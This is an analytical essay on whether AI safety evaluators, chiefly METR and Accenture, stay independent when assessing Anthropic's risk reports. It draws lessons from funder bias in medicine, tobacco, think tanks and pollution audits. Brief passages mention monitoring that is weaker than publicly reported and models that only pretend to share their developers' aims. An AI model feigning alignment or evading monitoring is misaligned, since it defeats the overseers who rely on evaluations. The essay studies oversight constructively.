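METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk at least four times in 2026. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about parts of the argument. In May, it considered whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this" (METR, 2026).

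METR's October review was harsher. It covered the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that people didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR also said that examples missing from the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

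In November METR turned to the speed of AI development. Anthropic had told the public in its August report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had some defence, because it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public version would still have left readers more reassured than the company was.

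METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own estimate of the company's progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

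These findings are evidence of independence because a captured evaluator, one that served Anthropic's interests, would be less likely to publish them. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or captured. She guesses that an independent evaluator in METR's position would have had a 60% chance of publishing the October criticism, and a captured one a 20% chance. After reading it, she should think there is a 75% chance that METR is independent. Mild criticism should move her much less, because a captured evaluator would also publish some of it to look credible. If the probabilities were 60% and 50%, she should think the chance of independence is about 55%.

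The finding about speed is weaker evidence than it looks. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. The result could therefore fit the theory that alarm about AI serves Anthropic. That theory doesn't explain as easily why METR also published a lower figure. The speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR measured progress using models from all developers, and METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low.

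The criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is harder to explain away. Regulators learn from it that the company's safeguards are weaker than its public report implied, and investors get no reason to value the shares more highly. The suggestion that the models may have crossed a warning threshold is similarly hard to explain away, because Anthropic's reputation for safety depends partly on respecting its own thresholds.

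METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all four times. The obvious explanation is that the risk was low, as few people would expect the models of early 2026 to cause a catastrophe on their own. But METR may also be comfortable criticizing Anthropic's evidence and find it much harder to announce that a model was too dangerous to use. That verdict could cost Anthropic billions of dollars and lead it to stop welcoming METR into its offices.

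Outsiders can use METR's reasoning in October to check its judgment of Anthropic. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't very capable, it should rise as they improve, unless Anthropic's safeguards improve too. METR would need a very good explanation if it later found the same low risk with much stronger models and similar safeguards.

Anthropic hasn't visibly punished METR for its criticism so far. It gave METR more access in October, after the critical review in May. The October and November findings were more embarrassing, and their effect on the relationship isn't yet known.

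Redactions limit what readers can check. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. That evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where it mattered most, and a friendship or the hope of a job is most likely to affect judgements about ambiguous evidence.

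The Frontier Risk Report offers a better check on favouritism than any single review of Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the report. Somebody could remove the companies' names from METR's findings, ask outside experts to rate how serious each problem was, and compare those ratings with how severely METR described it. If METR consistently used softer language about Anthropic for equally serious problems, METR's critics would have stronger evidence of favouritism than they have now.

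### Evaluators with other paymasters

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, published in October, include expertise as well as independence. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. METR meets the financial criteria for independence (no equity and no financial dependence), unless the free tokens count as financial dependence. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic announced as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case.

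Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that the company also said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which didn't exist yet.

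If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could easily afford to lose that. But for the managers who run the evaluation, Anthropic may be by far the most important client, and their careers could depend on keeping it. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has good reason to want the tool to work reliably. But a public warning that Anthropic's models were dangerous would raise awkward questions about Accenture's own use of them.

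Accenture has an advantage over METR because it is large enough to stay in business without Anthropic's goodwill. Its consultants are also less likely to have spent years in the same social circle as Anthropic's safety researchers. Whether that makes them more critical will depend partly on whether they know enough to find the problems. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

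Apollo Research wants the companies it tests to pay a fair market price for the tests. It refuses fees that depend on the result and won't take other grants or investments from those companies. These rules stop a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator may still hope for the next contract, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

Transluce depends on donations from the companies' staff. Anthropic employees gave 32% of its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI employees gave 6%. It had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy, but the policy allows them if it discloses them. Karnofsky said in February that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to potential reviewers, which suggests that more evaluators may soon depend on such gifts. Anthropic could argue that these evaluators don't depend on the company because the gifts come from individuals. That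 argument would be weaker if Anthropic's matching programme added the company's own shares to the gifts.

SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score by almost a quarter in total, even though its main funder is Tallinn. If stricter criteria lowered every company's score by a quarter, the cuts are little evidence that SaferAI is willing to offend Anthropic in particular. They are much stronger evidence of SaferAI's independence if Anthropic's score fell further than its rivals' scores.

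SaferAI also isn't among the evaluators that Anthropic named in October, so it probably has less access to lose than METR and can rate the company poorly without worrying that Anthropic will stop answering its questions. But SaferAI probably would not have learned that Anthropic's private estimate of its own acceleration was less reassuring than the public one, which METR found out because Anthropic had shared the private report.

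## What do better-studied fields show about funders, gatekeepers and findings?

Nobody has measured how much an AI safety group's verdicts depend on who pays it or whom its staff know. Medicine has hundreds of studies of this kind, because most clinical trial reports name their funders and researchers can compare the results with those of similar trials. Researchers have also measured the influence of eminent biologists and traced technology companies' funding within universities. These findings apply to AI safety only to the extent that the same causes are at work there.

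### Who pays for drug trials

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. In it, Lundh and four co-authors combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those funded by other sources. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

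Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. Only four papers compared side effects, too few to support a conclusion.

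Lundh and his co-authors found no sign that company-sponsored trials were sloppier than others. Sponsored studies did about as well on standard checks of whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling patients, followed patients to the end and reported all their outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment.

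The checks miss the gap because they examine how researchers carried out a trial, and a company can gain its advantage before the trial starts or after it ends. Before the trial, it can choose a convenient comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be carried out flawlessly and still not show whether a competitor's drug is better. Afterward, authors can describe an ordinary result generously. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate" these biases.

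The Cochrane review can't rule out the innocent explanation that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that really are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight, so the example illustrates the finding but couldn't establish it alone.

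Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap, but publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results and shelve the rest, was important. Suppose a company runs ten trials comparing its drug with an equally good rival, and its drug does better by chance in five. If it publishes those five and only one of the others, readers see five wins in six trials, and no quality check on the six will reveal the missing four. Oostrom suggests that preregistration, publicly recording a trial before running it, may overcome this bias.

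### Who chooses the questions

A sponsor can also influence a field by funding some questions and not others, without changing the result of any study. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, describe how the American tobacco industry did this. By 1986 its research council had given independent scientists more than $130 million, which led to nearly 2,600 papers, and much of the research was sound. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous.

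Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether technology companies were in a position to influence AI research in the same way. They searched the websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They counted research funding separately from financial ties of any kind, including student fellowships, internships and consulting at any point in a career.

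| Professors | Type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | Research funding | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| All 267 | Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 |
| The 49 who had published on AI ethics | Research funding | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| The 49 who had published on AI ethics | Any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 |

The paper is best known for finding that 84% of the professors, and 97% of those who had published on AI ethics, had a financial tie. For research funding alone, the figures are 52% and 58%, a gap of only about two professors. All four percentages exclude professors whose ties couldn't be determined. Among all 267 professors, the share with research funding could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The exclusion probably exaggerates the ties, because one line about a Google award is enough to count as a "yes", while a "no" requires a full CV.

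Abdalla and Abdalla give good evidence that industry money was common among the people best placed to judge the industry. They did not compare what professors with and without that money wrote, so their figures don't show whether it changed anyone's judgement. They also say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence academics, and point out that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through lawsuits.

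Later work suggests that the ties have grown and that authors often don't disclose them. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), large technology companies fund a growing number of AI papers, which other researchers cite more often than papers without such funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article calling for evidence-based AI policy and found that the article didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. Those five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders.

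The most detailed recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. Bak-Coleman, the lead author, also mapped the connections among AI evaluators. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any such tie. The share of individual authors with a tie was lower, at 21%, since one was enough for an article to count. About a third of the academic editors also had a tie, which the published articles never mentioned.

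The study also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists wanted to study or chose scientists whose interests already suited them. But 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, so the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled is at least plausible.

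### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Prominent people can discourage new ideas without paying anyone. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to find 3,076 small research areas around the scientists' recent work.

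The comparison group was 31,142 research areas around eminent scientists who were still alive. Each living scientist was close in age to one who had died, and the two had published papers in the same journal in the same year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. Output followed similar trends in both groups before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the difference that appeared afterwards.

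After a star died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison areas, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Within five years that rise had made up for the loss. Most of the rise came from people who had hardly published in the area before. They worked on its central questions with newer ideas, mostly without building on the star's papers. The number of outsiders' papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%.

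Few of the stars had the control over grants or journals that would have let them keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, a very large American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. In areas that lost one of the better-funded stars, outsiders' output rose by about 18%, compared with about 1% in the other areas.

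The stars' collaborators may have had more direct power. After one of the most-cited stars died, outsiders published about 14% more if few of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels, but did not publish detectably more if a larger number had. Outsiders also seemed to gain less in areas where researchers mostly wrote papers with one another. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because areas with powerful or close-knit co-authors may differ in other ways, and some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

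Outsiders may also have stayed away for reasons other than fear. For example, they may have reasonably expected a brilliant competitor to make most of the discoveries first. Outsiders who did move in gave up other work to do so, and total output didn't rise. Their papers generally didn't overturn the star's. The study measured who enters an area and what ideas they bring, which is related to criticism but distinct from it.

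### New America and Google

In 2017, the think tank New America broke with Open Markets, a programme run by Barry Lynn that studied monopolies and often criticized large technology companies. Emails that became public give an unusually close view of how a donor can influence an organisation from the inside. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017).

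In June 2016 Lynn was about to hold a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was hoping for more money from Google and told Lynn in an email to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". A year later the EU fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets published a short statement applauding the fine. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter. Within days she told Lynn that his programme had to leave.

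Lynn said that Google's reaction was the reason, and he had told Slaughter so in writing at the time. In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for this "absolutely false". She said Google had known Open Markets' position for years, and blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to follow the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. In an essay quoted in LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017), she wrote that New America told all its donors they couldn't control the results of what they funded. Google said that it respected the independence of the groups it supported and would keep funding New America (Hackett, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, 2017).

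Slaughter could be right that Google never asked her to dismiss anyone, and Lynn could still be right that he lost his job because of Google. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) describes an email in which Slaughter dismissed Lynn for failing to give notice when his programme's work affected others. Her earlier email suggests that his work affected them by putting their funding at risk. In a recording of a staff meeting after the story broke, she said that basic courtesy required warning donors about really bad news.

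New America did not depend on Google for most of its money. All its corporate donors together provided 12% of its revenue in 2016, though this figure may leave out Schmidt's own gifts. Epoch AI relies far more heavily on Coefficient Giving than New America did on Google. But Cohen also reports that New America expected to spend much more than it raised in 2017, which would make losing any large donor more damaging.

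The emails are between Slaughter and Lynn, so they don't show what Schmidt said. The public knows about the dispute only because Lynn took it to a newspaper, and we can't infer from one scandal how often think tanks quietly drop critics or how often donors tolerate them. If Google did want to silence Lynn's team, it failed, because the team set up its own organisation and continued to campaign against the company.

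### Does a philanthropist resemble a drug company?

A drug company sells the product its trials test, so it profits from a favourable result even if the result is wrong, at least until somebody finds out. A philanthropist who funds research on the dangers of AI gains nothing from a wrong answer and could waste a fortune acting on it. We therefore can't apply the ratio of 1.27 to Coefficient Giving's grantees, or even infer from medical research whether any bias they had would make them too alarmed about AI or too soft on Anthropic.

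The drug evidence applies much better to AI companies that pay for tests of their own models. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate a product it sells, much as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Even if such an evaluation used careful methods, readers could not tell whether it was fair without knowing which tests were not run, which results were not published, and whether the conclusions were more favorable than the evidence justified.

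A donor with shares in an AI company has incentives somewhere between those of the philanthropist and the drug company. Suppose a charitable foundation holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares, and a critical report would lower their value by 2%, leaving the foundation with $100 million less to give away. A drug company in its position would want to suppress the report. A philanthropist who thought the report would help prevent a catastrophe should gladly accept the loss, but the shares give him a motive to doubt the report.

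Studies with mixed funding offer a rough comparison. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) found that trials with for-profit funding were more likely to have a favourable outcome than those with nonprofit or mixed funding. The difference came mainly from drug trials that used surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for whether patients live longer or feel better. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a similar pattern in research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable effect, but seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding did.

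This is mildly reassuring about donors who hold shares, but a single donor with mixed motives lacks the restraint that several payers with different motives can place on one another. The problem with surrogate endpoints applies to AI safety, whoever pays, because evaluators have to infer from tests how a model would behave with real power.

The findings about topics apply best to philanthropists, because a donor can narrow a field's questions while sincerely wanting true answers. For example, a donor who trusts Anthropic may find a proposal to test its models more useful than a proposal to ask whether it should exist. Researchers could check for this by sorting publicly disclosed grants by the question they address, then comparing Coefficient Giving's grants with those of funders who have no financial or family ties to Anthropic. A difference would show which questions depend on a few donors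 for their funding, but it would not prove bias, since the funders might disagree about which questions matter.

The results on eminent scientists don't depend on greed either, since those scientists presumably wanted to know how cells work. Newcomers to AI safety could be just as reluctant to challenge its leading figures, some of whose friends and former colleagues decide on grants. They might find it harder than the biologists did, because the biologists already had jobs and could apply to a public funder with many panels. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to keep control more easily in fields that need expensive equipment, and unreleased AI models are even harder to get access to than most equipment. But criticizing a company's strategy doesn't take a laboratory, and anyone can publish an essay online. Nobody can repeat the study in AI safety to find out which of these differences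 matters more, because it took 452 deaths to measure a change of 8.6%, and AI safety has lost only a handful of people of similar standing.

New America is the closest match for a safety group that takes money from Anthropic's staff. At such a group, one team's report on Anthropic could put another team's budget at risk, and a director trying to protect her colleagues might ask for a softer report before any donor had complained. The match is poorer for groups that rely on Moskovitz. He has publicly said that Anthropic should slow down, whereas Google was defending itself against the EU when Lynn applauded the EU's fine against it.

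## Which remedies would make criticism more independent?

New America told its donors that they couldn't control its research, but Slaughter still worried that criticism of Google would cost her other programmes money. A rule against donor interference doesn't help much if people censor themselves. Other remedies include paying for criticism, keeping interested parties from choosing the critics, and disclosing critics' ties to readers. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

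### Prizes

In 2022 members of the effective altruism movement ran a contest for criticism of their own ideas and organisations. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, Lizka, Joshua and Fin explained that they expected people to produce too little good criticism, given its value. Red teaming means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. In *Announcing a contest*, the organisers offered $100,000, which came through a grant programme of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

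The contest's organizers received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates, a relative outsider to the movement, won $25,000 for rebuilding GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and showing that it handled uncertainty badly. Jennifer Lin and Lukas Gloor each won $20,000, Lin for a review of an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world and Gloor for a new approach to population ethics, which deals with decisions that affect who will exist. Seven runners-up got $5,000 each. One had attacked Open Philanthropy's $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform. Another, Haydn Belfield, used the history of nuclear weapons to warn that well-meaning people in AI could convince themselves that they were in a race with a dangerous opponent. Belfield's essay was the closest in subject to the later dispute about Anthropic's strategy.

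GiveWell's response is the clearest evidence that the contest changed anything. GiveWell accepted part of an entry about its estimates for deworming programmes, and said that making the correction earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. It also opened its own contest. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, one judge announced a public tracker to keep valid criticisms from being forgotten. But the main contest didn't become a regular event. A forum user who wanted the prizes back wrote in *Prizes for EA red teaming* that, as they understood it, the prizes had stopped because FTX had funded them.

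One entry that won nothing was about Bankman-Fried, who was paying for the contest. Its author argued that relying on his money gave the movement a reason to accept opinions that suited him, and that the movement hadn't recognised this conflict of interest. FTX collapsed weeks after the organisers announced the winners. The entry didn't predict a fraud, and a judge who later recommended it disagreed with some of its claims, but it was still an unfortunate criticism to overlook.

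Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, had predicted a broader problem from the rules. He welcomed the prize money but thought the organisers wanted criticism of the movement's tactics, and perhaps its strategy, only from people who accepted its basic assumptions. He listed 21 of these assumptions and strongly disagreed with 13. The list included utilitarianism, an emphasis on what people can measure, and distributing money through grant applications.

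Mowshowitz objected partly to the contest's judging criteria. The organisers said they wanted to reward entries that changed their minds about something important, but they also planned to look for seven virtues, including being "constructive and action-relevant". He argued that organisations often use this demand to avoid criticism, because it penalises anyone who notices a problem without having a solution. This matters for AI companies because someone may be able to show, for example, that Anthropic's plan depends on a false assumption without knowing what Anthropic should do instead.

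The results were better than Mowshowitz had feared. Two of the runners-up criticized effective altruism as a whole, and Gloor's entry questioned the foundations of a field that many effective altruists rely on. Mowshowitz won $1,000, although many judges disagreed with him. But the list of winners doesn't show how many people read the rules and decided not to enter. One judge also suspected that the deepest entries tended to make the least specific recommendations. If so, the demand for constructive criticism would have counted against them.

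In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest about its own beliefs on AI, asking for new considerations about when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest drew entries from 135 people or teams (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). Two entries won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each, for a total of $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). The interest-rate post that questioned forecasts of early AI won one of the $50,000 prizes. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

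Most of the winners thought AI was less dangerous, or further away, than Open Philanthropy did. The funder was therefore willing to pay people who doubted the main reason for its AI grants, which is evidence against the charge that it rewards only alarm about AI. But when a reader asked what had changed, Schukraft replied that the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". Mowshowitz pointed out in the comments that nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found convincing. Next time, each judge could publish their estimates of the probability of catastrophe from before and after reading the entries, and name the argument that changed their estimate most.

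The contest also didn't cover Open Philanthropy's strategy. A donor can lose an argument about when powerful AI will arrive and still fund the same groups. A prize for the best case that Open Philanthropy had been wrong to trust Anthropic would have been a much harder test of its tolerance for criticism.

Prizes are cheap for the donor partly because entrants risk working for no pay. The 2023 prizes came to about $1,700 per entry and the 2022 prizes to about $350. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, a three-month investigation costs $62,500, which is more than the largest prize in either contest. People will therefore mostly enter work they have already done or can do in their spare time. Prizes also do little to reduce the fear of losing funding. A director who expects a critique to cost her group $80,000 in grants won't publish it for a small chance of winning $50,000.

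### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide much stronger evidence for a different remedy. Since 1996, the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently inventing measurements.

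In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe testing a new audit system with a state pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories required to file audits in two regions to the new system for two years. The rest kept choosing their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

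Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system made such reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the factories in the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI safety, which is too small a field to replace everyone who has a conflict of interest.

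Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

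The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments helped. The auditors may also have behaved better because they earned more and had more to lose. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding.

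The central pool would be easiest for AI companies to copy. Each company would pay a fee into it, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the pool's managers would pay evaluators at fixed rates. Anthropic has said that money for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources, and it could start by contributing the money it plans to pay Accenture. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their pool themselves, so they didn't test whether factories would keep paying into a system that made them look worse. AI companies might leave a voluntary pool if its evaluations made them look worse.

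Assigning evaluators at random would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a company that knows which one can hire it every time, while a random draw would select it 20% of the time. But the AI Evaluator Forum has only 12 members, with different specialities, whereas more than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. Once the pool's managers excluded groups with close friends at the company or shares in a rival, they might have only one or two candidates left for a difficult evaluation. Pooling the money would at least help new evaluators enter the field, because they wouldn't need to persuade a company to hire them first.

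A second team could also repeat a random 20% of an evaluator's tests, for example tests of whether an AI agent can complete a given task or whether a company's safeguards block a dangerous request. Repeating a judgement that catastrophic risk is low is much harder, because nobody can measure that risk directly. If the pool paid evaluators for agreeing with the second team on such judgements, it would reward them for sharing that team's assumptions. The second team should instead check the evidence and reasoning behind the judgements, which would require the company to give it the same access as the evaluator.

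Companies and donors can't copy the legal part of the Gujarat reform by themselves. The regulator there could close a factory that didn't file an audit, although about 30% of factories failed to file one each year. METR can't penalise Anthropic for a bad result or require it to let evaluators in. More honest reports would still inform the public, but the Gujarat factories cleaned up in response to a regulator with the power to punish them. The reform also applies only to evaluators. A critic who argues that Anthropic shouldn't be building advanced AI isn't auditing anything, and would need another source of funding.

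### More donors, public money and longer grants

Having more donors helps only if they decide separately. Economists often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the "effective number" of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. For the eleven funders in the mid-2026 bulletin, the effective number was about 1.9 in 2025 and should rise to about 2.7 in 2026. The field is becoming less concentrated, but a group seeking money still faces the equivalent of fewer than three independent funders.

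Even that figure is right only if Longview Philanthropy makes its own judgements. If its donors always supported the same groups as Coefficient Giving, the effective number for 2026 would be only about 1.7. One way to measure a new donor's independence is to count how many of its grants go to groups that Coefficient Giving has turned down. A high count could also mean that the new donor had poor judgement, so someone would have to compare the quality of the work a few years later.

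Small organisations try to find more donors. In March 2026 Manifund (2026), a funding platform, published an appeal for Mox, a centre in San Francisco that houses AI safety and effective altruism projects. Mox wanted at least $450,000 from individuals and institutions, and thought it could use up to $1.2 million. If 100 donors each gave $4,500, Mox could offend any one of them and risk only 1% of that minimum. But the people who know and like Mox probably include many employees of AI companies, who might all take offence at the same article.

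Most governments have no shares in Anthropic to protect, and their budgets are large enough to matter. Canada and Germany's commitment of more than $200 million to LawZero shows how quickly public money can create an alternative employer. That money is for building safer AI, though, so LawZero's staff would have to find time to criticize other people's plans. Governments also have political interests. An American agency might hesitate to fund a report that called a leading American company reckless, or be too eager to fund one if the president's advisers disliked the company. Review panels with members from several countries and fields would reduce this risk, as long as officials couldn't overrule them on individual grants.

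Longer grants would help existing groups without requiring new donors. If a group has three equally large donors on three-year grants that end in different years, it faces one renewal a year, and an angry donor can take away at most a third of its income in that year. If all three grants were renewed annually, the group could lose all its income within a year. Epoch AI's $68 million over three years gives it some of this protection, but it would still lose nearly all its donations if its main funder refused to renew in the third year.

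A group with an unrestricted grant can spend the money as it likes, so it can start a critique without asking permission. But the grant doesn't protect the group once it ends. A donor could promise one final year of funding to any group it drops, whatever the reason, to give the group time to find other support. This would be more useful than a promise never to punish critics, because anyone can check whether the donor paid. However, both measures would lead donors to spend more on groups that turned out to be doing poor work.

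### Disclosing a conflict

METR and the AI Evaluator Forum rely heavily on disclosure, which takes few resources and lets evaluators keep people with useful contacts. Disclosure can also make advice worse, as it did in an experiment with jars of coins reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005).

They recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate how much money was in each of six jars. The estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Other students examined the jars closely and gave the estimators written advice. Some of these advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers disclosed this to only some of the estimators. The jars contained $18.16 on average. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his dissertation,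 gives these averages:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said, and that others felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice more, but by only about $2.50. Their average guess ended up close to the true value, but their individual guesses missed it by $6.69 on average instead of $5.14.

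The effects on pay are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the prices of local houses, which people judged more accurately. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average of $236,137, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. Later replication has supported the effect on advisers more firmly than the harm to the people they advise.

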